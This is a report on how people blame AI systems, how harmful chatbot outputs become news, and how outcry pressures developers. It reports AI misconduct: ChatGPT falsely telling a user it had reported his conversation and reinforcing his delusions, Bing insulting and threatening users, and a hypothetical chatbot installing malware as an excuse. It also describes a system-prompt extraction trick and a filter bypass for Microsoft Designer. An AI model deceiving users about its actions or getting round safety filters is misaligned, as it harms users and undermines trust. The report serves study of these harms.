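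This is consistent with the hacking experiments, in which people often blamed the AI more than the human. Carro and Lagnado compared two parties with different roles in one story, whereas Bigman and colleagues compared a human and a machine in the same role. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, they too found that people judged the human more harshly for the same choice.

The results for the company itself are less consistent. In one experiment by Bigman and colleagues, participants were about equally angry at a company whether its algorithm or its employee had discriminated (65 and 60, not a statistically significant difference). They had disliked the use of an algorithm from the start, so the news of discrimination added less to their anger. In another experiment, participants rated two companies side by side and judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly (54 against 60).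 Bigman and colleagues suggest that the direct comparison may have made the difference more noticeable, or that motive affects answers about blame and punishment more than answers about outrage.

Anger can return when people see a human motive behind the software. Participants were more outraged by a biased algorithm if its programmers were men at a company known for sexism. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants blamed the developer and the user more, but not the AI, when an AI system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision. A developer's apparent attitude can therefore affect how people react even when they don't think the machine itself is prejudiced.

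These findings may not carry over fully to chatbots and image generators. A sexualised picture of a child is shocking whatever produced it, whereas bias in a hiring algorithm is hidden in a set of scores, and whether people see it as wrongdoing depends heavily on motive.

People can want to punish a machine even if they don't regard it as a person. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews the small amount of research on this. In one experiment, people gave up some of their own reward to reduce that of a computer program that had treated them unfairly, though they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer. In other studies, participants said they wanted to punish AI systems but doubted that it would deter them. Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which punishing the developer does not satisfy people who hold the AI responsible.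 Nobody has yet measured this gap. If it exists, some people may not be content with a fine or a new filter and may want the company to withdraw the chatbot.

### When blame spreads to other AI systems

One system's failure can also damage the reputation of others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found in 13 experiments with 3,724 people that participants generalised the failures of government AI systems more broadly than those of humans.

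*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) examined reactions to deliberate wrongdoing. In its first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In some versions, the assistant installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. In others, it installed ordinary software. After reading about the misconduct, people thought worse of chatbot assistants in general, whose average score for likely immoral behaviour rose from 2.7 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. The score for human assistants also rose, from 2.7 to 3.5, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

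In the second experiment, the assistant had a name, and the 684 participants answered questions about AIs and humans in general. This time the misconduct made people think worse of all AIs but not of all humans, although they judged the individual AI less harshly than the individual human.

The first experiment's results conflict with those of Longoni and colleagues, and the choice of groups may explain why. Manoli and colleagues suggest that personal assistants seem as alike to outsiders as chatbots do, so people judge the others by one bad assistant. The second experiment's design may partly explain its double standard, because "humans in general" includes the participants themselves and everyone they know, and few people would think worse of that whole group because of one dishonest assistant.

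If blame spreads in this way, a careful developer gains less from its safeguards than it deserves, because the public may hold a competitor's failures against it. The developer also has a reason to want stricter safeguards across the industry.

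## How does a harmful output reach the news?

A harmful output can reach the news by four main routes. A user may post a screenshot, and other people then get similar results. Members of a forum may make and trade outputs until some reach a large platform. Someone may publish a test of a product or leak a document about it. A lawsuit may make private conversations public. Different people choose the cases on each route, so the route affects which harms the public hears about. It also affects how well anyone can check the story and how long it takes to come out.

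### Screenshots and Bing's "Sydney"

When a chatbot gives a strange answer, the user decides whether to post it, and others decide whether to share it. A screenshot is weak evidence until other people get similar answers, as they did with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023.

Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, on 7 February and gave access to people from a waiting list. A few days later, a Reddit user asked Bing where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing replied that the film had not come out yet, kept saying the year was 2022, and told the user, "You have not been a good user." Another Reddit user posted a conversation in which Bing wrote sadly about being unable to remember earlier chats.

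The programmer Simon Willison (2023) collected these and other examples in *Bing* on 15 February. He wondered whether the *Avatar* screenshots were a prank but decided they were probably genuine, because they resembled what other people were getting, the poster's comment history looked normal, and a technology writer he trusted had described similar behaviour.

Willison's post spent a full day at the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and then Elon Musk tweeted about it. In *Analytics* (2023), Willison counted 959,000 visitors, of whom 721,000 came from Twitter, 49,500 from Hacker News and 8,300 from Reddit. He assumed that Musk's tweet accounted for the vast majority of the Twitter traffic. If so, one person's tweet to a huge following brought in up to three-quarters of the readers, although the examples had come from ordinary users on forums.

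Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, told The Ringer (2023) that he had also started talking to the chatbot after seeing screenshots that users had posted of their attempts to test its limits. On 14 February he talked to Bing for two hours and asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of ourselves that we hide. Bing said that its name was Sydney, Microsoft's code name for the chatbot. It then told Roose that it loved him and that he was unhappily married.

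Roose's column appeared on 16 February with the full transcript of about 10,000 words, and the story made the newspaper's front page. A full transcript is better evidence than a screenshot because readers can see what led to each answer. Here they could see that Roose had steered the chatbot towards dark subjects, as he acknowledged in the column.

The evening before the column came out, Microsoft had already acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of posts for people testing the chatbot, that Bing could become repetitive or adopt the wrong tone in conversations of 15 or more questions. On 17 February the company limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. Bing also began to decline questions about its feelings.

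Microsoft thought that a long exchange could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Willison's *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023) quotes Mikhail Parakhin, a senior Microsoft executive, on a related failure. If a user wrote rude or strange messages for several turns, the model could lose track of who had written what and predict the user's next message instead of replying to the last one. A cap on turns ends most conversations before they reach that point.

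Roose's column was probably not the only cause of the cap on chat length, which Microsoft introduced a day later. Microsoft had already said in a post on 15 February that it might add a tool for restarting conversations. The same day, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that the company might experiment with limiting the length of chats. Users' posts and Roose's questions before publication may therefore have influenced the decision as much as the column did. Microsoft attributed the cap to "a handful of cases" in which long chats had confused the model.

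Many users wanted longer chats back, and the following week Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 per day. Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reported that the limits rose to 20 and 200 in March and to 30 and 300 on 1 June. The increases were partly a response to complaints, but Microsoft was also changing the system prompt, and Parakhin described one new version as a precondition for allowing longer conversations.

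Deepa Gupta, a user in India, had reported much the same behaviour three months earlier. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes the complaint he posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. Gupta wrote that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had insulted him and told him that nobody would believe him if he reported it. The Microsoft representative who answered did not seem to understand the complaint. Mollman could not verify the conversation, but Microsoft confirmed that it had tested an earlier chatbot under that name in India.

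Hardly anyone noticed Gupta's post until Ben Schmidt, who works on data visualisation, drew attention to it on 20 February 2023. In November few people had access to Sydney or knew what it was, so readers could not easily try it. By February many people could, including journalists such as Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press. When he tested Bing, it produced text comparing him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

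Screenshots are a poor guide to how often a chatbot goes wrong, because many come from people trying to make it do so. In an interview carried by GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi called the Bing cases "literally a handful" among a million testers. Axios' *The public loves trying to push chatbots over the edge* gives a similar picture of Snapchat's chatbot in April 2023. Snapchat put the share of undesired answers at 0.01%, and the most common kind repeated inappropriate words from the user's question. Both figures come from companies defending their products, but a failure that is rare in ordinary use can still be easy for a determined user to reproduce.

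### Forums and the Taylor Swift images

Some people make harmful outputs to impress or entertain one another. They share whatever they find clever or arousing within their group and have no reason to tell a journalist. When an image spreads beyond the group, outsiders usually have no evidence of which tool made it.

In January 2024, sexualised AI-made images of the singer Taylor Swift reached X. Graphika, a company that studies social networks, traced them to a thread on 4chan, a message board notorious for hateful content. Users there made a game of creating lewd pictures of famous women and encouraged one another to get round the filters on several image generators, including Microsoft's Designer. According to The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024), the first explicit AI image of Swift appeared in the thread on 6 January, and the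 images reached the messaging app Telegram 11 days later and X the day after that.

AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X on 24 January 2024. The Verge's *Trolls have flooded X with graphic Taylor Swift AI fakes* (2024) reported that one post received more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts and stayed up for about 17 hours before X suspended the account. NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* reported 27 million views in 19 hours. The two outlets may have counted different posts or checked them at different times.

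On 25 January the technology news site 404 Media reported that members of a Telegram group had shared the same images a day before the images flooded X. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quotes this report. 404 Media and the Times both describe a one-day gap between Telegram and X, but 404 Media's dates are almost a week later. If the Times's dates are right, some of the images were on X for about six days before they reached a mass audience.

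Graphika found that Swift was not the most frequent target in the 4chan community, according to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*. Many other actresses, singers and politicians appeared there without causing an outcry. But Swift had a huge, well-organised group of fans, who demanded that X remove the images and posted flattering pictures of her under #ProtectTaylorSwift. By 26 January the White House press secretary had called the images "alarming", according to Jamaica Observer's *Outrage over deepfake porn images of Taylor Swift* (2024).

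The protest may also have helped the images spread. The Verge reported that as people discussed the viral post, other accounts reposted the pictures. In some regions, X listed "Taylor Swift AI" as a trending topic, which led more people to the images. X later blocked searches for Swift's name for several days, though reporters could still find the images by misspelling it.

Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords within a few hours of the story spreading, according to Platformer, and announced further protections on 29 January. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* links the change to the site's reporting. 404 Media had named Designer and explained that people got past its filter by describing the objects, positions and composition of the picture instead of using sexual terms.

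The timing suggests that the publicity made a difference. Forum users had been looking for ways round the filters since early January, and Microsoft closed this loophole only after the images became news. But the company may not have known about it before then. In that case, the reporting helped by showing Microsoft in detail what to fix, and the public's anger may have added little.

Microsoft did not confirm that Designer had produced the images and was still investigating in February. OpenAI denied that its tools were involved. CJR's *Taylor Swift deepfakes could be the tip of an AI-generated iceberg* (2024) notes that members of the Telegram group kept sharing sexual images made with other software. A Graphika analyst said that these communities see new restrictions as "just another obstacle" to overcome.

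When Grok began to "undress" women in public replies two years later, the images appeared on X from the start.

### Tests and leaked documents

In a watchdog test, testers choose which harm to look for before anyone has complained. In August 2025, for example, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They classed just over half of its 1,200 answers as harmful. Because the researchers prepared the requests, that figure does not measure how often teenagers receive harmful advice. But a test has the advantage that other people can repeat it, at least until the company changes the product.

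A simple test can take only a few days. Soon after the Bing chatbot launched, Dmitri Brereton checked the answers in Microsoft's own demonstration and found that the chatbot had made up many of the figures in a financial summary of the clothing company Gap. Testers also make mistakes. Willison repeated a criticism that Bing had listed a short cord as a drawback of a cordless vacuum cleaner, then apologised after learning that a version with a cord existed.

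A leaked document can show what a company told its model to do. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got Bing to print its system prompt by pretending to be a developer at OpenAI. Chatbots can invent such documents, but other people obtained essentially the same text by different methods, so it was probably real. According to the timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024), the technology site Ars Technica covered these leaks on 10 February 2023, three days after the chatbot's launch.

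Documents from inside a company can be more damaging because they may show that managers approved of the behaviour. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of internal Meta guidelines that had allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, so it could not dismiss the story as a few isolated answers. Leaks like this depend on someone with access taking a risk, and a document may circulate inside a company for a long time before anyone does.

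### Lawsuits and Allan Brooks's transcripts

A harmful conversation with a chatbot usually stays private unless the user, or a relative with access to the account, shares it. Some families share these conversations in lawsuits. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint quoted his conversations with ChatGPT, and the press reported them immediately.

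In a lawsuit, the family and its lawyers choose both the case and the quotations. American law generally protects journalists who report court documents fairly and accurately, which makes such quotations safer to print. But a complaint presents only one side, and outsiders often cannot see the rest of the conversation, which may contain replies that help the company's defence.

Users who survive can go to a journalist instead. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. The episode lasted nearly a month. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes what happened when Brooks realised none of this was true and tried to warn OpenAI.

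Brooks first asked ChatGPT to report the conversation. It replied that it had done so and that staff would review the case, but ChatGPT cannot request a review, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the "severe psychological impact" and offered to send the transcripts. The team explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. When he protested, he received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, without success.

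Kashmir Hill of The New York Times published a profile of Brooks in August 2025. She also put him in touch with Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. Adler analysed the transcripts, which ran to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. He published his analysis on 2 October, about five months after the episode. He found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as problematic.

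In this case, press attention led to better evidence. Adler had the whole conversation and knew how the company's tools worked. But he could read it only because the user had recovered from his delusions, kept the transcripts and agreed to share them with a stranger. Someone who still believes what a chatbot has told them is unlikely to complain about it.

Gupta and Brooks both complained to the company before their cases became widely known, and neither got a useful reply. Complaints that a company resolves quickly are unlikely to make the news, so these cases don't show that companies ignore most complaints.

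### Do moral and negative stories spread further?

Research on other subjects suggests that angry or negative posts attract more attention, though the effects vary in size and some are disputed. In 2017, the psychologist William Brady and colleagues analysed about 560,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more retweets.

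Those data were observational, so the words may not have caused the extra retweets. People may use stronger language about events that would have spread anyway. In 2021 Jason Burton and colleagues used several sets of tweets to compare the idea that moral words make tweets spread with a deliberately absurd one, that the letters X, Y and Z do. The model based on moral words did no better than the absurd one.

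Experiments on headlines give firmer evidence of a smaller effect. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) used data from Upworthy, a news site that had shown randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same story. For a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, enough to turn 1,000 clicks into about 1,023. Differences between readers or stories cannot explain the result, because the headlines were randomly assigned. But the study measured clicks, and people may share stories for other reasons.

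None of these studies was about AI, and there seems to be no comparable experiment on stories about harmful outputs. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how hostile Reddit posts about AI were. It classed 30% of posts as toxic in communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, compared with 4.4% in general AI communities. In the general communities, about two-thirds of the toxic posts attacked AI systems or companies. The study shows that AI makes some people angry, but not whether the angry posts spread further than the calm ones.

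The Bing case also suggests that a harmful output can reach the news without outrage. Willison called the chatbot "hilariously inappropriate" and wrote that he had been laughing at the examples all day. Many of his readers may have shared the post because it was funny or strange. The Swift images spread among people who were appalled by them and people who wanted to see them, and view counts don't show how many were in each group.

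### Exaggeration along the way

A story can also change as it passes from one writer to another. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In early 2026, a post by Atherton on the AI Incident Database's blog stated prominently that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

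The blog post had already made a bold claim, and the newspaper added the word "study", which suggests a systematic measurement. Abraham and colleagues, one of whom works for the organisation behind the database, call the post informal. They point out that incident counts cannot show how common a harm is without data on how many people use the technology and how many cases go unreported. A rise in recorded fraud could reflect more fraud, wider use of AI or more coverage.

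Circularity is also a risk, because the database collects most of its cases from the press. If a newspaper treats a summary of press reports as independent research, readers may think a new source has confirmed what they had already read.

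## How does an outcry put pressure on a developer?

An outcry can cost a company money if users cancel, business customers leave, investors sell their shares or prosecutors open a case. Safeguards also cost money and can make a product less popular. Economists who study campaigns against banks, oil companies and timber firms have worked out when a company weighing these costs gives in, and much of their reasoning applies to AI developers.

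### When does a company give in?

Campaigners often pressure a company directly instead of asking the government for a new law. The economist David Baron called this "private politics" in *Private Politics* (2003), because the two sides do not rely on lawmakers or courts to settle their dispute.

Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, turned the idea into a model. An activist makes a demand, promises a reward such as public praise if the company meets it, and threatens harm such as bad publicity if it doesn't. The company gives in if

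profit after the change + reward ≥ profit without the change − harm

So the harm and the reward together must at least equal the profit the company would lose by changing. Some companies refuse on principle, regardless of the amounts. In the model, the more likely a company is to give in, the more the activist demands and the more harm it threatens. A company with a reputation for giving in easily may therefore face tougher campaigns.

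An outcry over a chatbot usually has no leader who could promise to end it. The company can only hope that a safeguard will prevent further losses. A simpler condition fits this situation better:

p × L > C

L is the size of a possible loss, p is how much the safeguard lowers the chance of that loss, and C is the cost of the safeguard, including any revenue the company loses by adding it. If several losses are possible, the company adds up p × L for all of them. Money it has already lost does not count, because no safeguard will bring it back.

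The table applies this condition to two imaginary companies. All the figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

| | Subscription chatbot | Social platform with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users leave | 30% × 40 = 12 | 5% × 40 = 2 |
| Business customers or advertisers leave | 10% × 200 = 20 | 5% × 200 = 10 |
| Fines and damages | 10% × 100 = 10 | 10% × 100 = 10 |
| **Expected loss avoided** | **42** | **22** |
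| Building and running the safeguard | 10 | 10 |
| Revenue lost because of the safeguard | 15 | 40 |
| **Cost of the safeguard** | **25** | **50** |

The chatbot company adds the safeguard and the social platform does not. The main difference between them is how they earn money. The chatbot company charges subscribers a fixed monthly fee, so an extra hour of chatting uses computing power without bringing in more revenue. The social platform can show advertisements during that hour, so it loses more if the safeguard makes its chatbot less engaging.

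Prosecutors could change the platform's decision by making a fine more likely. If the safeguard then lowered the chance of a fine by 40 percentage points instead of 10, the expected loss avoided would rise from 22 to 52, just above the cost. The platform could also look for a cheaper safeguard. If it restricted the chatbot only for teenagers and lost 8 in revenue instead of 40, the cost would fall to 18. This restriction may prevent nearly all the same losses if most of the anger is about children.

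Real companies do not know these numbers and may never write them down. The condition also leaves out that managers sometimes add a safeguard because they think it is right.

### Safeguards that forestall a law

A company may also change its product to make a stricter law less likely. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this for pollution. Companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily, and consumers then decide whether to spend time and money campaigning for a law. If the companies have already done enough, the law would add too little to justify a campaign.

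As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a strict law on chatbots would be worth $100 million to parents, and a successful campaign for it would cost them $60 million. If companies voluntarily introduce safeguards worth $50 million to parents, the law would add only $50 million, so the parents don't campaign. If the campaign cost $120 million, the parents wouldn't campaign even if the companies did nothing. If it cost only $10 million, the companies would have to offer safeguards worth at least $90 million to prevent it, and they might prefer to risk the law being passed.

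Voluntary safeguards are therefore most likely when a campaign is neither too easy nor too hard to organize. An outcry makes campaigning easier, because many people are already angry and paying attention. This can give companies a new reason to act, but a very large outcry may make a law so likely that voluntary measures no longer seem worthwhile.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on seventeen toxic chemicals that the American government did not regulate at the time. Emissions of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. The researchers used a statistical method to allow for the possibility that pollution leads people to join such groups. But companies also had to start publishing their emissions in 1987, so embarrassment may account for some of the fall.

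Voluntary measures seem to reduce support for laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments in which fairly modest environmental programmes run by companies made voters, activists and government officials less interested in strict regulation, especially when every company in the industry took part. If people react the same way to AI, a developer could reduce demand for a law by adopting a safeguard that does much less than the law would.

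In the model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2013), being able to give in to activists hurts a company when there is no regulator, because activists keep up an expensive boycott in the hope that the company will change. When there is a regulator, being able to give in helps the company, because it can change just enough to avoid regulation.

### Users and business partners

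Boycotts seldom reduce a company's sales by much. Brayden King, who studies campaigns against companies, explains in the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017) that people keep buying things out of habit and that many who join a boycott were never customers. Both reasons could apply to chatbots. Many people who were angry about Grok's images had probably never used Grok, and someone who relies on ChatGPT at work may keep paying for it after reading a shocking story.

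Even so, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) cites estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. King's research suggests that publicity matters more than lost sales. The amount of media attention predicted success better than the number of people who signed a petition or stopped buying, and it had a larger effect on companies whose reputation had recently declined. However, the press probably pays more attention to serious accusations, and companies may give in to those more readily even without the coverage.

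Publicity also fades. King suggested in 2017 that companies might do better to wait out a boycott, because there were too many for people to follow any of them for long. A company that expects an outcry to last a week has less reason to change its product than one that expects months of lawsuits and hearings.

Business customers may be quicker to leave than individual users. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website risks its own reputation if the chatbot insults someone, and it can often buy a similar model from another developer. Campaigners have used this kind of pressure in other industries. Baron and Diermeier describe how the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, tried to make the timber company Boise Cascade stop logging old-growth forests. Few consumers bought directly from Boise Cascade, so the group targeted well-known shops that sold products made from old-growth wood.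 Kinko's and Home Depot agreed to stop selling them. Lowe's agreed before the group had run any advertisements against it, and Boise Cascade then stopped the logging.

Like those shops, app stores have power over a developer, since a chatbot company could lose many users if Apple and Google removed its app. Apple and Google do not always use this power. In January 2026 three US senators asked them to remove X and Grok from their stores, but both apps stayed available.

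A company that has given in also has a reason to want its competitors to give in, because it now has costs that they don't. After Citigroup agreed to the Rainforest Action Network's demands on lending, its chief executive offered to call the next two banks on the group's list and urge them to make similar changes. An AI developer with strict safeguards has another reason to want its competitors to adopt them, since people may think worse of its chatbot when a competitor's produces harmful output.

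### Investors

Share prices seem to respond to publicity. King studied 133 boycotts of American companies that five national newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005. According to his employer, the Kellogg School of Management, the companies' shares fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage if the boycott continued. A 0.5% fall would take $5 billion off the value of a $1 trillion company. BYU News describes an earlier study of 342 protests by King and a colleague, in which shares fell by 0.1% for each paragraph of coverage in The New York Times, regardless of the protest's size.

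Other studies of boycotts have had conflicting results, and in one the companies' shares rose on the day of the boycott. Long articles may also contain more damaging facts, so investors could be reacting to the facts rather than the publicity.

The best-known example involving AI is the fall in the shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, on 8 February 2023. *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) reports that an advertisement for Google's new chatbot, Bard, showed it wrongly saying that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. Another telescope had done so in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake, and Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8%, or about $100 billion.

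The one-day fall in Alphabet's share price after Bard's mistake is weak evidence about harmful outputs. Bard's answer injured nobody, and few people would find it offensive. Investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind, because ChatGPT was growing very fast and Microsoft had announced its Bing chatbot the day before. Most of Google's revenue came from search advertising, which a better chatbot could threaten. Some investors may also have been reacting to an event Google held in Paris that day to show more of what Bard could do. A one-day fall also does not show how much the mistake cost Alphabet in the long run.

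A case from February 2024 is somewhat more relevant because it involved outputs that many people found offensive. Google's Gemini had drawn Second World War German soldiers as people of colour, and Google stopped it from making pictures of people. Alphabet's shares fell by about 4% on the following Monday, but investors could again have been worried mainly about Google's ability to compete.

Studies that cover many cases of harmful output would be more informative, but they are hard to find. A related study, *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026), compared American companies with high and low ESG scores, which rate how a company manages environmental, social and governance risks. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, companies with low scores did about four percentage points worse than those with high scores, after allowing for how much each stood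 to gain from AI. The gap was mainly due to the social part of the score, especially data privacy and security.

Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had started to worry about AI failures at badly managed companies. They left out technology firms to focus on companies that use AI, so they did not measure how investors treat developers. But their finding suggests one reason a harmful output might have little effect on a company's share price. Investors who expect the company's AI to cause some trouble may have already lowered the price.

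Companies acknowledge the risk in their filings. Microsoft has warned in its annual reports since 2018 that flawed AI could damage its reputation or lead to legal claims. Such warnings show that a company has thought about the problem, but not how much it expects to lose. American law requires listed companies to disclose important risks, and company lawyers tend to list many because doing so helps protect the companies if shareholders sue.

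A private company has no public share price to show how investors react to an outcry. xAI was privately owned when Grok's images of undressed women spread, and it announced on 6 January 2026 that it had raised $20 billion. The investors had probably agreed to most of the deal before the outcry, but the outcry evidently did not stop it.

### Officials, courts and insurers

Officials can force a company to hand over documents, and courts can make it pay. In March 2026, a jury found that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times, in a case brought by the state. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had to pay $375 million, the most the law allowed. The case was about children's safety on Meta's platforms in general, so chatbots were only a small part of it.

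Even a penalty of this size may have little effect on a large company. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164.5 billion, or $450 million a day, so the penalty came to less than one day's revenue. But other states can bring similar cases, and a court can order a company to change its product, which may cost much more than the penalty. Since 2025, legislatures have also passed laws on intimate images and companion chatbots.

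It is less clear whether existing law makes companies liable for what their chatbots write. An American law known as Section 230 has long protected platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. The Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek told Reuters that letting a user post something troubling is different from producing it, but that the legal questions were still unanswered. This makes it hard for a developer to estimate the losses in the inequality.

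Insurance can reduce the pressure on a company if the insurer pays the damages, but some insurers have become wary of doing so. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A company without cover has more to lose from each lawsuit. But an exclusion for all generative AI applies however careful the developer is, so lower premiums for companies with good safeguards would be a stronger incentive.

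### Meta's chatbot rules for children

Meta came under several of these pressures within two weeks after Reuters published rules from an internal company document in August 2025. The document, which was more than 200 pages long, allowed Meta's chatbots to flirt with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the Reuters article, carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

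Meta removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them and before the article came out on 14 August. The outcry can't have caused that change, though the prospect of one may have. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies".

Officials reacted quickly. On 15 August Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation. He asked for every draft of the rules, the names of the people who had approved them, and anything Meta had told advertisers and app stores about the safety of minors, according to his office's announcement, *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025). The same day, Brazilian authorities gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. On 18 August the attorney general of Texas began an investigation of Meta and Character.AI. On 20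 August *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots* (Chalfant, 2025) reported that senators from both parties had written to Meta.

On 25 August, in response to a leaked Meta document, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They said they were "uniformly revolted" and would use all their powers to protect children (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). They described the best-known cases as those with "media-friendly hooks" and warned of signs of wider harm.

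Meta announced further changes on 29 August, fifteen days after the article. Reuters' *Meta to add new AI safeguards after teen safety concerns* (2025) described them as temporary. The company was training its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide and self-harm with them. The Decoder (2025) added that the chatbots would also avoid discussing eating disorders with teenagers, who would lose access to characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl".

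The senators, the attorneys general and the press all acted in the same two weeks, so it is hard to tell which pressure mattered most. Common Sense Media (2025) published its own tests of Meta AI the day before Meta's announcement and recommended that nobody under 18 use it. Meta could hardly have prepared the changes in a day, so the tests are unlikely to have caused them unless the company knew of the findings beforehand.

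Earlier publicity had not led Meta to remove the passages. The Wall Street Journal had reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with teenagers, and many of the attorneys general had complained to Meta in May. The main new fact in August was that senior staff had approved such behaviour in writing, which gave prosecutors a document they could use in court.

Stone said that Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had pointed out. The same rules allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people", and to write false stories about real people if it added a disclaimer. The attorneys general mentioned these subjects only in a footnote, as matters for another time. The August changes closely matched what had angered people and, like the cheaper safeguard in the invented example, mostly left adults' use of the chatbots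 alone.

Senator Edward Markey then wrote to Meta, asking it to stop minors from using its chatbots altogether and to reply by 29 September (Senator Edward Markey's office, 2025). In October, Meta instead announced controls that would let parents turn off their children's private chats with AI characters, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pauses Teen Use Of AI Companions*.

On 23 January 2026, Meta went further and announced that teenagers would lose access to AI characters until a new version was ready. The Associated Press' *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) reported that this would also apply to people who said they were adults but whom Meta's software suspected of being teenagers. Fortune (2026) noted that Meta had disclosed the pause quietly, in an update to an old blog post. The New Mexico trial was due to start on 2 February, which suggests that it influenced the decision.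 But the parental controls were also unfinished, and Meta may have wanted to avoid more bad cases while it worked on them.

Three days later, a court made public some of Meta's internal documents from the New Mexico case. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), the state alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions despite safety staff's warnings that these could have sexual conversations. The filing also alleged that he had at first opposed parental controls. Meta told Engadget that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram (*Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*).

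If the allegations are true, Meta knew about the risk well before August 2025, and its own staff could not get it to act. Their warnings did Meta little harm while they stayed private. Once outsiders learned about the rules, the warnings mattered more because they could help prove in court that executives had known.

Meta kept adding safeguards after the first outcry had faded. In July, ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) reported that the company would warn parents about possible suicide risk. Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) reported that in October Meta began letting parents see the topics of their children's chats, though not the conversations themselves. By then Meta had lost the New Mexico case, so it had more reason to expect that doing nothing would be expensive.

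### Can bad publicity bring users?

Some people first hear about a chatbot when it does something shocking, and a few of them will want to try it. An outcry can therefore bring a company new customers as well as drive some away.

The best evidence comes from a 2010 study by Jonah Berger, Alan Sorensen and Scott Rasmussen of how reviews in The New York Times affected sales of novels. A bad review reduced sales by about 15% for well-known authors but increased them by about 45% for unknown ones. Readers often remembered the title but forgot that the review had been bad. By the same logic, an outcry would help an obscure chatbot more than it would help ChatGPT, which almost everyone has heard of.

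An outcry over a harmful output may also attract users by showing what the product can do. Someone who wants to make sexual images of a classmate can learn from the news which tool to use. Such a user may be worth little to a company that sells to businesses, but a platform that makes its money from advertising can profit from the extra visits.

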